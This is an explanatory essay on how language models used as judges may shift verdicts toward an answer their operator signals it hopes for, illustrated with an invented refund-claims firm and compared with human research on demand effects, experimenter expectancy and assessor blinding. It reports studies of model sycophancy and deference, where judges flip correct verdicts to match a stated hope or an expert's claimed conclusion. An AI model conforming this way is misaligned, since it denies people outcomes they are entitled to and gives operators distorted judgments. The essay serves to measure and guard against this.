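# Demand characteristics in language model judgments when operators signal a preferred answer

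## What it means for a model to give the answer its operator hopes for

A demand characteristic is a cue that reveals to a person or model which answer the questioner hopes for. The term comes from experimental psychology. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) credits it to a 1962 paper by the psychologist Martin Orne and warns that participants may work out what a study is testing and change their behaviour to suit the experimenter. The same danger arises with language models. Companies, researchers and public agencies now send them thousands of requests to label, grade, approve or reject something, and the instructions often reveal which answer the sender would like. If the answers drift towards that preference, the sender's findings will partly reflect what it hoped to find.

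Suppose a firm that sells household goods has 1,000 refund claims to settle. It sends each claim to a language model with the same page of instructions, which contains the firm's refund rules, and asks for one word, "approve" or "reject". It then sends all 1,000 claims again, changing the instructions only by adding one sentence: "We are hoping to see most of these claims rejected."

### The parties and the terms

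The firm is the operator, the person or organisation that sends a model cases to judge and writes its system prompt, the standing instructions it reads before each request. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses "operator" in nearly this sense for those who build on its programming interface, as distinct from end users. A judge model is a language model that an operator asks to assess, label or score some material, and its answer on one case is the verdict. Some judge models only read what they receive, but a tool-using judge can also run code, query data or inspect files before it answers. In the refund case, it might look up the order. The reasoning trace is the text that many models write while working towards an answer.

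The sentence about rejections is a preferred-answer signal, meaning anything in the prompt from which a reader could infer the verdict the operator hopes for. A signal can also be less direct, such as a system prompt's request for a weekly total of "money saved through rejected claims." The neutral prompt is the same prompt without the signal.

In a psychology experiment, the operator would be the experimenter, and the system prompt would be the experimenter's instructions. The judge model resembles a participant, since its own responses are the data, but in the refund case it is closer to an assessor, the person in a clinical trial who examines patients and records whether they improved. An expectancy effect is a change in results caused by what the experimenter or assessor expects to find. Hope and expectation can differ, as when a firm expects fraud and hopes for none, but a single sentence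 often conveys both.

The standard protection is blinding, which means withholding from the judge any information that would reveal the hoped-for result. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) points out that researchers running clinical trials decide in advance what an outcome assessor may know, while those who use language models in evaluations often don't report the judge's input. The refund firm could blind its judge by deleting one sentence from the prompt. The effect of that sentence is also easier to study in a model than in a person. A person who has read it can't forget it and judge the same claim afresh, but a model that keeps no memory between requests can judge every claim with and without the sentence.

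Sycophancy is a related term in AI research. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines it as a tendency to affirm a user's stated or implied stance even when that conflicts with accuracy or sound judgement. *Ask Don't Tell*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, says that chatbots sometimes tell users what they infer the users want to hear. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five ways of measuring sycophancy in the literature, and notes that the word's older meaning, calculated flattery for personal gain, presupposes a human motive. A demand effect in a judge model presupposes no motive, only that the model's verdicts move towards the hoped-for answer when a hope appears in the prompt and nothing relevant to the case has changed.

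### Four reasons a verdict may move

Suppose the firm finds 126 more rejections in the second batch than in the first. Only those caused by the model conforming to the firm's hope count as a demand effect. Verdicts can also change because of random variation between runs, because the new sentence is a legitimate instruction, or because it contains real evidence.

A model's verdicts vary at random more than many operators may assume, even at a temperature of zero. *Temperature* is the setting that controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compare pairs of answers to 50 prompts ten times, with identical inputs and the temperature at zero. On average, two runs disagreed on 6.4% of items. All the disagreement came from ten close calls, on which two runs gave different verdicts about a third of the time. If the refund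 judge's verdicts varied as much, two runs under the same neutral prompt would differ on about 64 of the 1,000 claims.

A model's decision on a borderline refund request can change from one attempt to the next. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on refund requests and similar claims under written policies, a real counterpart to the invented firm. Of 310 requests written to be borderline, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved 65 between a quarter and three quarters of the time over four attempts. Which requests are borderline depends on the model. On a separate set of 34 that DeepSeek found close, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 each gave the same answer both times on 32.

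Harmless changes of wording also add to the variation in verdicts. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) re-ran one judge model on 300 conversations after changing the output format and asking for reasons before the verdict. The judge gave the same verdict in 275 of the 299 usable cases, or 92%, and the verdicts that changed had no dominant direction. That comparison cannot separate the effect of the new wording from run-to-run noise, but it shows why the refund firm needs a placebo sentence, an added sentence of similar length that expresses no preference, such as "We are hoping to process most of these claims this month." *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) corrects arithmetically by counting only the changed verdicts in excess of chance. Across its twelve bias tests, the median language model judge of 2026 still changed 9.7 verdicts in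 100 beyond that level.

A legitimate instruction, unlike a signal of the operator's preferred answer, changes which verdict is correct. If the firm had added "Reject any claim without a dated receipt", a rise in rejections would be the intended result. OpenAI wants its models to follow a chain of command that includes applicable instructions from developers, users and OpenAI itself. A claim with no receipt that deserved approval before the new rule would deserve rejection after it, and a judge model that ignored the rule would be at fault.

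Evidence changes the information a judge has without changing the rules it applies. For example, "The courier's photograph shows this parcel undamaged at the door" ought to affect the verdict on a claim for damage in transit, so a stable verdict is not always a good one. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) found that seven judge models kept their verdicts on 94.5% of edits that should not have mattered, but on average responded to only 31.9% of edits that should have. Models this insensitive to relevant changes could be mistaken for models that resist pressure.

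When an operator says it hopes for rejections, it gives the model no new rule and no information about any parcel, so a claim that deserved approval before still deserves it. If the model now rejects that claim, the remaining explanation is conformity to the operator's hope.

An operator's hope is ambiguous when the prompt doesn't say how to decide. The operator may be hinting at a stricter standard, and a model trained to follow operators might reasonably apply one. The hope might also be weak evidence, since a firm that wants most claims rejected may have reason to think that most are bad. Yao and colleagues addressed both possibilities by telling their models, in both versions of the prompt, to decide each request by applying the written criteria to the verified facts. This fixes the standard and the facts, so the hope adds little except pressure, and an operator who wants a stricter standard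 can still write it into the criteria.

### A lower threshold or poorer discrimination

A genuine demand effect can take two forms, which call for different repairs. The judge model may distinguish good claims from bad as well as before but need less evidence to reject one, or it may lose some of its ability to tell them apart. Signal detection theory, a set of statistical methods for studying how observers pick signals out of noise, provides a measure of each.

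Imagine that the judge places every claim on a scale of how bad it looks and rejects those beyond some point. Let H be the share of bad claims that it rejects (hits) and F the share of good claims that it rejects (false alarms). Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, who apply the theory to language models, give the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

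Here z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.85) is about 1.04. The sensitivity, d′, measures how far apart the good and bad claims lie on the judge's scale. The criterion, c, is the judge's threshold for rejecting a claim, which is positive when the judge is reluctant to reject and negative when it rejects readily.

This table uses invented figures for 1,000 claims, of which 400 should be rejected and 600 approved under the firm's rules.

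| | Neutral prompt | Hope added, threshold falls | Hope added, discrimination falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad claims rejected (of 400) | 340 (85%) | 376 (94%) | 280 (70%) |
| Good claims rejected (of 600) | 90 (15%) | 180 (30%) | 150 (25%) |
| All rejections | 430 | 556 | 430 |
| Correct verdicts | 850 | 796 | 730 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 2.07 | 2.08 | 1.20 |
| Criterion c | 0.00 | −0.52 | 0.08 |

When only the threshold falls, the judge catches 36 more bad claims and turns away 90 more honest customers. It still ranks the claims in the same order, so the firm could in principle restore the old results by moving the threshold back. In the last column, the judge has stopped using some of the information in the claims, so the firm will get a worse mix of errors than before wherever it sets the threshold.

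Accuracy alone can miss the difference between a model's sensitivity and its threshold. On a test of whether a model should call a software tool, Dong and colleagues found that Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. But Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, many of them wrongly. Model size alone doesn't determine the threshold either. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B fell on opposite sides of neutral in the same study. Thresholds may be easier to shift than sensitivity, since *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found that instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests, mainly shifts the threshold and hardly changes sensitivity. That result is about training, though, and a sentence in a prompt may not have the same effect.

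A model's preference for one answer word can also be mistaken for a threshold. Dong and colleagues checked for this by reversing the question, so that "No" became the answer in favour of acting. In four of the 16 models they tested, most of the apparent caution was a preference for the word "No". The refund firm could run the same check by asking the model whether to approve each claim and, separately, whether to reject it.

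Signal detection theory describes how a model's verdicts changed but does not identify the reason. A new rule about receipts would lower the threshold for rejection, just as an operator's hope might. The experimenter therefore has to design the study to rule out noise, instructions and evidence as causes.

### Counting the verdicts that change

The simplest measure of a signal's effect is the verdict shift, the change in percentage points in how often the judge gives a verdict when the operator adds a signal and the cases stay the same:

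verdict shift = 100 × (rejections with the signal − rejections under the neutral prompt) ÷ number of cases

In the column where the threshold falls, the verdict shift is 100 × (556 − 430) ÷ 1,000, or +12.6 points. It can be calculated without knowing which claims are good, so it is easy to use, but for the same reason it cannot show on its own whether the change did damage.

For that one needs the harmful flip, a verdict that was correct under the neutral prompt and becomes wrong once the signal is there. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, express it as a rate among the verdicts that were correct to begin with:

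harmful flip rate = 100 × (verdicts that go from correct to wrong) ÷ (verdicts correct under the neutral prompt)

The judge got 850 claims right under the neutral prompt. If the lower threshold only turns approvals into rejections, the 90 additional good claims the judge rejects are harmful flips, and the harmful flip rate is 90 ÷ 850, or 10.6%. The 36 additional bad claims it rejects are helpful flips, which go from wrong to correct. Accuracy falls by the difference between the two counts, which is 54 verdicts in 1,000.

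In the column where discrimination falls, the judge rejects 430 claims both with and without the signal, so the verdict shift is zero. But with the signal, at least 60 bad claims change from rejection to approval and at least 60 good ones change from approval to rejection. A firm that watched only its rejection rate would miss these changes. All 120 are harmful flips, a rate of 14.1%, which is higher than in the case with the visible shift.

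A judge's accuracy can stay nearly the same even when many of its verdicts change. Brown and colleagues gave tool-using judges a note saying that an expert had already reached the opposite of the judge's own earlier verdict. The note reported a conclusion rather than a hope, but flips are counted the same way in both cases. Across roughly 980 items, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 78 harmful flips and 81 helpful ones, and its accuracy went from 74.7% to 75.1%. Claude Opus 4.7 made 287 harmful flips and 150 helpful ones, and its accuracy fell from 76.3% to 62.3%. Helpful flips do not imply better judgement, since Brown and colleagues attributed 29% of them, across all four judges in the study, to plain deference that happened to produce the right answer.

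Flip counts also need a correction for noise. If two neutral runs differ on 64 refund claims, about 32 of the differences would on average look like harmful flips, even without a signal. Brown and colleagues reduced this problem by judging each item three times with the note and three times without it, then comparing the majority verdicts. This works well when the judge clearly leans one way. But if the judge would approve a claim half the time, the majority verdict is also equally likely to go either way, so a second set of neutral runs is a more reliable baseline.

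### Why training could produce conformity

The idea that models lean towards the answer their questioner favours dates from the early 2020s. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces it to two papers. In 2022 Perez and colleagues automatically generated tests of model behaviour and found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues examined whether five AI assistants, given free-form writing tasks, matched users' views, gave in to them on matters of fact or copied their mistakes. The models in those papers are long out of date, but the explanation developed around them is still the leading one.

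A model's tendency to give the answer its operator hopes for starts with how developers turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer trains the assistant to score well on that prediction. The score therefore also reflects whatever people like besides accuracy. Shapira and colleagues report that Sharma's group found people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Cheng (2025) found that participants rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

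Shapira and colleagues worked out when such a preference makes the trained model more sycophantic. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let p be the share of the untrained model's answers that agree with it. For gentle training of strength β, their result comes down to

change in p ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for correcting)

The reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers determines whether agreement becomes more or less common, and the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model agrees, scales the change. This factor is 0.25 when the model agrees half the time and about 0.02 when it agrees one time in fifty, so the same gap has roughly a thirteenth of the effect when the model is already nearly certain. To see how often the gap favours agreement, researchers collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers for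 each prompt and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement earned the higher average on about 30–40% of prompts, so human feedback does not reward it in every case. Selecting the best-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

Applying these results to the refund firm is an inference, because the experiments concern a user who states a belief in conversation, while the firm states a wish in a system prompt and may never read most of the verdicts. A habit of agreeing with users could carry over to operators. Training to obey operators could also produce the same rejections without any tendency to agree, if the model treats the operator's hope as a weak instruction. Experiments are needed to determine whether models represent that hope at all.

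## Experiments on people who guess, or know, the hoped-for result

Psychologists have studied the human version of this problem for more than sixty years, in both participants and assessors. Participants in an experiment may guess which result the researcher wants and act to produce it. Assessors often know which result the research team wants and have to rate a patient, a pupil or a fingerprint despite knowing it. A judge model is somewhat like both. The findings for the two groups differ, and the differences help us work out what to expect of a model.

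### Orne and the good subject

Martin Orne wanted to know whether hypnotised people obey more readily than others, so he needed a task that people who were awake would refuse or soon abandon. *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) describes his failure to find one. In one attempt, the participant was given about 2,000 sheets of random digits and asked to add adjacent pairs, which came to 224 sums per sheet. The experimenter took the participant's watch and promised to return eventually. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up. In a more frustrating version, participants drew a card after finishing each sheet, and every card carried the instruction to tear the sheet into at least 32 pieces and start another. They tended to continue for several hours. Afterwards, they said they had taken the task for an endurance test or something similar.

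These informal trials, with three or four people in each group, show obedience to an explicit instruction, not a demand effect. To get from obedience to demand effects, Orne reasoned that people who put up with so much must believe that the experiment serves a purpose and want to have been useful to it. Participants often asked him at the end whether they had ruined the experiment. A "good subject" treats the experiment as a problem to solve, works out what the researcher hopes to show, and helps to show it. The clues include campus rumours, the wording of the recruitment notice and the procedure itself. For example, anyone who takes the same test twice with a treatment in between can see that the researcher expects a change.

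Orne tested the idea more directly with an imitation of a sensory deprivation study. Participants spent four hours alone in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water, a sandwich and some optional sums, so they were not deprived of sensation. One group signed release forms and had a red panic button. The experimenters gave the ten controls no button and told them that they were controls. The groups differed in the direction Orne had predicted on 13 of 14 measures, and six of those differences were significant at the lenient 10% level. The button implied, without any instruction or stated wish, that something unpleasant was likely to happen, much as a weekly total of "money saved through rejected claims" implies what a refund firm would like to see.

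Two of Orne's observations matter for judge models. He insisted that a cue can affect only participants who perceive it, and in his first study using the concept, the predicted behaviour appeared only in people who could state the experimenter's hypothesis. He also suspected that cues work best when they convey the purpose without being obvious, because participants who are fully aware of the researcher's hopes may try especially hard to be honest. Orne saw a parallel in work by the psychologist Robert Rosenthal, in which offering experimenters money for "good results" markedly reduced the bias in their data. If models behaved the same way, an explicit statement that the operator hopes for rejections could shift verdicts less than a subtle hint.

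### People who help, resist or worry about themselves

Orne's contemporaries doubted that most participants try so hard to help the experimenter. Weber and Cook (1972), in *Subject Effects in Laboratory Research*, distinguished several roles a participant may adopt. The good participant tries to confirm the hypothesis, and the negative participant tries to undermine it. The apprehensive participant cares less about the hypothesis than about looking competent, healthy or decent. Weber and Cook added a faithful participant, who follows the instructions without acting on guesses about the hypothesis, which is roughly what an operator wants from a judge model.

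The same cue can produce different results depending on which role a participant adopts. If a researcher expects people to give in to group pressure, a good participant gives in, while an apprehensive one may hold out so as not to look weak. In a 2008 experiment of this general kind, Nichols and Maner told participants the hypothesis at the start. Corneille and Lush, in *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, report that participants who cared more about making a good impression were less likely to follow it. Suspicion doesn't reliably produce bias either. Cook, Bean, Calder and colleagues (1970), in *Demand Characteristics and Three Conceptions of the Frequently Deceived Subject*, used an easily guessed hypothesis and found no bias in performance in the condition where participants had most reason to be suspicious.

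The argument became heated because well-known findings depended on it. Orne suggested that participants in Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, who seemed to believe they were giving a stranger electric shocks, may have been playing a part. Milgram replied by asking whether the whole notion was built on distrust and hidden motives. In 1971 Page and Scheidt tried to reproduce the "weapons effect", in which seeing a weapon supposedly makes people more aggressive. According to Corneille and Lush, they generally failed, and found the effect only in participants who knew the hypothesis and seemed willing to go along with it.

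Corneille and Lush clarify the dispute by separating three things that earlier writers had conflated: whether participants have worked out the hypothesis, whether they are inclined to comply or resist, and how they then produce the response. Participants can fake an answer, but they can also come to experience what the situation suggests. A null result is therefore hard to interpret, since it could mean that nobody noticed the cue, that everyone noticed but nobody cared, or that the effects of compliance and resistance cancelled out. The same three explanations are possible when a judge model's rejection rate doesn't change.

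### What happens when researchers announce the result they want

Researchers can measure the effect by telling some participants what result they expect, telling others nothing or the opposite, and comparing the answers. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* (Coles, Wyatt and Frank, 2025) combined 252 effects from 52 such studies. On average, participants' answers shifted towards the stated hypothesis by 0.21 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31). A shift of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

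The effects vary widely around this small average. Coles and colleagues calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a comparable new study should lie. It runs from −0.46, a moderate shift away from the hypothesis, to 0.89, a strong shift towards it. If the true effects follow a bell curve, the reported spread implies that about a quarter of them run against the hypothesis. A researcher who knows only that a demand cue was present therefore can't say with confidence which way it shifted responses.

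Some of the largest individual studies have found nothing at all. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five well-known political science experiments in five online surveys with more than 12,000 respondents. In one, people read about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally, and some of them read a version that stressed the group's right to free speech. The original hypothesis was that this version would make readers more willing to allow the rally. Mummolo and Peterson told a random share of respondents what the hypothesis was. Their measure of demand is a difference between two differences:

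demand effect = (treatment − control, hypothesis stated) − (treatment − control, hypothesis not stated)

Telling respondents the hypothesis did not strengthen the results in its favour. In another survey, Mummolo and Peterson told some respondents to expect one result and others to expect the reverse, and neither group changed its answers to match. The only borderline result came from a study of partisan news, where respondents who knew the hypothesis were slightly less likely to confirm it. A second survey did not replicate this effect.

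Mummolo and Peterson also offered some respondents a $0.25 bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay, the bonus increased the effect in a study of attitudes to war by 14 percentage points and the effect in a study of welfare by about five, though the second increase was borderline significant. In samples from the survey company Qualtrics, the bonus had no detectable effect. So at least some people could produce the hoped-for result, but did so only when offered a bonus.

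These surveys are limited as evidence about judge models for two reasons. First, many respondents weren't paying attention. With no information given, a third picked the right hypothesis from a list afterwards, and in the first survey an explicit statement raised that share by only 14 to 19 percentage points. Second, each respondent saw only one version of the article, so even those who took the information in had to work out which answer would help the researchers. Someone who had read the version without the free-speech argument would have had to realise that a less tolerant answer was the helpful one. A judge model told that its operator hopes for rejections doesn't have to infer the preferred answer.

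Inattention can't explain every null result. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) covers 2,254 people on Prolific, another recruitment site, who divided money with a stranger, judged a moral dilemma or did an exercise meant to change their attitudes to a social group. Telling them the hypothesis changed what they believed the study was about, but had no detectable effect on their behaviour, judgements or attitudes.

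### An attempt to produce false results on purpose

Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, told participants which direction the experimenters wanted. They imagined an unscrupulous researcher who wants to reverse a known result, and so told participants that they would do the experimenters a favour by choosing a higher, or a lower, amount than they normally would. This instruction appeared in red on the screen, and in the laboratory sample a recorded voice also read it out. The method comes from de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), who used it in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* to estimate limits on demand effects, which averaged 0.13 standard deviations across 11 tasks.

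The participants were 236 undergraduates, 756 Mechanical Turk workers and 732 people on Prolific. They made eight decisions about money, grouped into pairs that normally show a familiar result when compared. In one pair, people had $20 and chose how much to give to a food bank, once with the researchers matching each dollar and once without. Matching normally raises the total the charity receives. To hide this, an unscrupulous researcher would ask people to give less with a match and more without one, then compare the two groups.

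The requests did not erase or reverse a real difference in any of the three groups. Among the undergraduates, matching raised the charity's average receipts by $7.65 when nobody asked for a favour and by $6.20 when the two conditions came with opposite requests. Across all eight decisions, a request for higher amounts raised the undergraduates' amounts by 0.10 standard deviations, which was only marginally significant, and a request for lower amounts had no detectable effect. The online groups responded a little more reliably, moving 0.08 to 0.15 standard deviations in the requested direction.

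The experimenters' requests did create a false difference in one pair of decisions, which tested whether people are more impatient about money available today than about money available tomorrow. Earlier researchers had found no difference with this method, and the undergraduates showed none whatever the experimenters requested. But in both online groups, opposite requests produced a statistically significant difference. The online participants were somewhat more responsive, and there were three times as many of them, so a small effect was enough to reach significance. Anyone who sends a model thousands of cases is in the same position. If rejected and approved claims don't really differ by, say, the customer's region, a slight bias in the verdicts could still make it look as if they do.

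Results like these have given economists some reassurance. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026) concludes that good design is normally enough and that demand is likely to have a limited impact. This is reassuring partly because economists usually want to know whether one treatment produces more of something than another, and a push that moves both groups equally cancels out of that comparison. The same push would still matter to a firm settling refund claims, because each claim it turns from approval to rejection denies a customer a refund. There is also little evidence from outside the laboratory. *The effects of demand characteristics on research participant behaviours in non-laboratory settings*, a systematic review, found only seven studies that met its criteria, and only one of those was an experiment.

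### Experimenters who pass on their expectations

Participants don't always have to guess the hoped-for result, because the person running the study may give it away. Rosenthal, who made this his subject, ran early experiments with Kermit Fode at the University of North Dakota in which student experimenters asked people to rate whether strangers in photographs looked successful. The students obtained the ratings they expected, whether of success or failure.

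Reviewers of that work were sceptical, so Rosenthal turned to animals, which can't guess a hypothesis. In *The Effect of Experimenter Bias on the Performance of the Albino Rat* (1963), Rosenthal and Fode gave a dozen students ordinary rats to train in a maze. Half the students believed their rats had been bred to be good at mazes, and half believed theirs had been bred to be bad at them. The supposedly bright rats learned significantly better. Rosenthal and Reed Lawson later found the same with rats in Skinner boxes, cages in which an animal learns to press a lever for food. Neither study found signs that students had falsified their records, so the students most likely handled the animals differently.

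*Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968) reports the most famous of these experiments. Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson, the principal of an elementary school in South San Francisco, told teachers that a new test had identified certain children who were about to make rapid progress. They had actually picked about one pupil in five at random. By the end of the year, the named children had gained about 12 IQ points and the others about 8. Nearly all the difference came from the two youngest grades. In the first grade, the named children gained 27 points and the others 12.

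Critics questioned the measurements. The educational psychologist Robert Thorndike pointed out in a 1968 review that the test was unsuitable for children that young and had given some classes absurdly low starting scores, which left room for large and meaningless gains. Later work supported a much smaller effect. *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ* (Raudenbush, 1984) combined 18 experiments and found that the effect depended on how well the teachers already knew the children. The false information had some influence when teachers had met the class only days before, but almost none when they had taught it for more than about two weeks and had better evidence from their own observations.

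Critics disputed Rosenthal's laboratory work too. Barber and Silver (1968), in *Fact, Fiction, and the Experimenter Bias Effect*, examined 31 studies and argued that most had not clearly demonstrated any bias. Rosenthal and Donald Rubin answered ten years later in *Interpersonal Expectancy Effects*, which summarized 345 studies. The effect was clearly real across the studies as a whole, but its average size varied too much between research areas for a single figure to represent it, from 0.14 standard deviations in laboratory interviews to 1.73 in studies of animal learning.

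A cleaner design came much later, from problems in research on social priming, the claim that briefly reminding people of an idea changes what they do next. Priming studies had reported that people walk more slowly after reading words associated with old age. In 2012 Doyen and colleagues found that this effect depended on the experimenter. As Corneille and Lush describe it, participants walked slower when the experimenter expected the words to slow them down and faster when the experimenter expected the words to speed them up.

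Gilder and Heerey (2018), in *The Role of Experimenter Belief in Social Priming*, then separated the effect of the prime from the effect of the experimenter's belief. In most priming studies, an experimenter who knows which prime a participant received also knows what result to expect, so the two effects can't be told apart. The Association for Psychological Science's *Experimenters' Expectations May Shape Priming Results* describes the method. Participants unscrambled sentences meant to make them feel either powerful or powerless. The experimenter entered one of these conditions into a computer and believed the participant would receive it, but half of the time the computer gave the participant the other one. Each experiment therefore had four groups, one for each combination of the prime the participant received and the prime the experimenter believed they received.

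In all four experiments built this way, participants' behaviour depended on which prime the experimenter believed they had received, not on which they had actually received. The tasks varied widely. In one, participants chose between concrete and abstract descriptions of everyday actions, in another they were timed sorting words, and the others concerned risk-taking and approach behaviour. Participants also tended to rate experimenters as friendlier, more attractive and more trustworthy when the experimenter thought they had received the powerful prime, so the experimenters were probably treating people differently without knowing it. An earlier experiment in the series, in which a computer assigned the prime and nobody in the room knew which it was, found no priming effect.

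Varying the signal independently of the truth carries over well to judge models. A refund firm could tell the model that the firm expects a batch of claims to be mostly fraudulent when most are honest, and the other way round, then see whether the verdicts follow the claims or the stated expectation. One difference is that Gilder and Heerey's participants met a person, with a tone of voice and a face, whereas a judge model receives text that an operator can read before sending.

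### Assessors who know which treatment should win

If a clinical trial is meant to show that a new drug works, an assessor who knows which patients received it also knows the hoped-for result for each patient, without anyone telling her. The best evidence on whether this knowledge affects assessments comes from trials that happened to use two assessors for the same patients, one who knew the treatment and one who didn't.

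Hróbjartsson and colleagues reviewed 21 of these trials, with 4,391 patients, in *Observer Bias in Randomised Clinical Trials with Binary Outcomes* (2012). The outcomes were ones such as "improved" or "not improved", and most called for some judgement. For each trial, they calculated the treatment's odds ratio, a measure of how much it changes the odds of an outcome, once from the blinded assessor's records and once from the unblinded assessor's. They then divided the unblinded figure by the blinded one, so a result below 1 meant that the unblinded assessor had rated the new treatment more favourably. The pooled result was 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.96, so on average knowing the treatment exaggerated its effect by 36%. Their second review, published the following year, covered 16 trials that used rating scales and found that unblinded assessors exaggerated the effect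 by 0.23 standard deviations.

In the first review, misclassifying a median of 3% of patients per trial was enough to produce the bias. Suppose that 50 of 100 treated patients and 40 of 100 untreated ones improve, an odds ratio of 1.5. If the assessor wrongly counts three more treated patients as improved and three fewer untreated ones, the odds ratio rises to 1.92. An auditor comparing the assessor's records with correct ones would find 97% agreement in each group and might think the assessor reliable.

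The MetaBLIND study, *Impact of Blinding on Estimated Treatment Effects in Randomised Clinical Trials* (Moustgaard et al., 2020), seemed to contradict these findings. It examined 1,153 trials from 142 meta-analyses and compared trials that had blinded their assessors with trials of the same treatment that had not. Across 46 meta-analyses with subjective outcomes, blinding the assessors made no difference on average (ratio of odds ratios 1.01, 95% credible interval 0.86 to 1.18).

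Hróbjartsson's reviews hold the patients constant and change only what the assessor knows, much as the refund firm holds its claims constant and changes one sentence. MetaBLIND compares separate trials, which also differ in their patients, doses, other care and how accurately they reported who knew what. Those differences add noise, and they could hide a bias or make one appear where there is none. However, Hróbjartsson's reviews may have collected the worst cases, because researchers pay for a second assessor when they already suspect that the first might be biased.

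The results also conflict less sharply than the headlines suggest. The two intervals overlap between 0.86 and 0.96, so an average exaggeration of 4% to 14% would fit both. An average bias close to zero can also hide biases in opposite directions. In the individual trials of the 2012 review, the ratio ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, so some unblinded assessors rated the new treatment much less favourably than their blinded colleagues did. That could reflect scepticism about the drug, an effort to be scrupulously fair or, in small trials, chance. The paired design is the better guide for a question about judge models, because it isolates the effect of what the assessor knows. But MetaBLIND gives reason not to assume that the average assessor is strongly biased.

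### Fingerprint examiners who know the story of the case

Forensic examiners' verdicts look most like a judge model's because they use fixed categories and concern material with a right answer. In *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications* (2006), Dror, Charlton and Péron tested whether examiners base their verdicts only on that material. A colleague showed each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the same examiner had declared a match about five years earlier. The colleague presented the pair as the prints that had led the FBI to wrongly link an American lawyer to the 2004 Madrid train bombings, then asked the examiner to ignore that background and judge the prints. Three of the five now said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one stood by the original verdict.

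A test of five people with one very strong story can't show how often context changes verdicts, and this one had no comparison group to measure how often examiners change their minds anyway. Dror and Charlton included a comparison in *Why Experts Make Errors*, published the same year. Six examiners each looked again at eight pairs from their own past casework. Half of the pairs came with a routine detail from a police file, for instance that the suspect had confessed or had been in custody when the crime took place. Examiners changed 4 of 24 verdicts with such a detail and 2 of 24 without one. Context may well have altered some verdicts, but the difference is far too small to be strong evidence.

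A confession is evidence of guilt, but it is not evidence that two fingerprints match, which is what the examiner has to judge. If the confession helped produce the match, a court that hears both will count the confession twice. Some laboratories have therefore adopted sequential unmasking, which releases case information to the examiner in stages. The refund firm has a similar choice when it knows that a customer has claimed five times this year. The model should see that history only if the firm's rules make it relevant, because otherwise it can only bias the verdict.

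An earlier study, *When Emotions Get the Better of Us* (2005), shows more clearly when context matters. Dror and colleagues had 27 untrained volunteers make 2,484 judgements about pairs of fingerprints, most of them accompanied by crime stories, disturbing photographs or subliminal messages meant to encourage a match. This context led the volunteers to declare more matches when the prints were ambiguous, but had no effect when the prints clearly differed.

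### What a judge model should do if it behaves like people

The results for Raudenbush's teachers and Dror's volunteers both suggest that an expectation influences judgment when the evidence leaves room for doubt, and has little influence otherwise. Signal detection theory gives a reason to expect the same of a judge model. If an operator's hope for rejections lowers the model's threshold for rejecting a claim, the verdict changes only for claims between the old threshold and the new one. A parcel that the courier photographed intact on the doorstep and one that arrived in splinters are both too far from the threshold to be affected. The refund requests most at risk are therefore the borderline ones, on which a model's verdict already varies from one attempt to the next. A judge model will look steady in a test that uses only clear-cut claims, even if it is unsteady on hard ones.

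The human figures can illustrate how large the effect might be at the invented refund firm, whose model rejects 430 of 1,000 claims under the neutral prompt. The table shows what happens if the model's threshold moves by the amounts found in people and its ability to tell good claims from bad stays the same.

| Size of the push, in standard deviations | Bad claims rejected (of 400) | Good claims rejected (of 600) | Verdict shift, in points |
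|---|---|---|---|
| None | 340 | 90 | 0 |
| 0.10, the undergraduates asked for higher amounts | 349 | 105 | +2.4 |
| 0.21, average in the meta-analysis | 357 | 123 | +5.0 |
| 0.89, top of its prediction interval | 389 | 265 | +22.4 |
| −0.46, bottom of its prediction interval | 287 | 40 | −10.3 |

This calculation converts the human effect to the judge's scale and does not forecast a model's behavior. The standard deviations in the human studies mostly describe how people differ from one another, whereas the judge's scale describes how claims differ. Still, the conversion shows what "small on average" can mean in practice. At the average human effect, 33 more honest customers lose their refunds. A firm that tested one model and found a shift of two points would have little reason to expect the next model to shift by the same amount, or even in the same direction.

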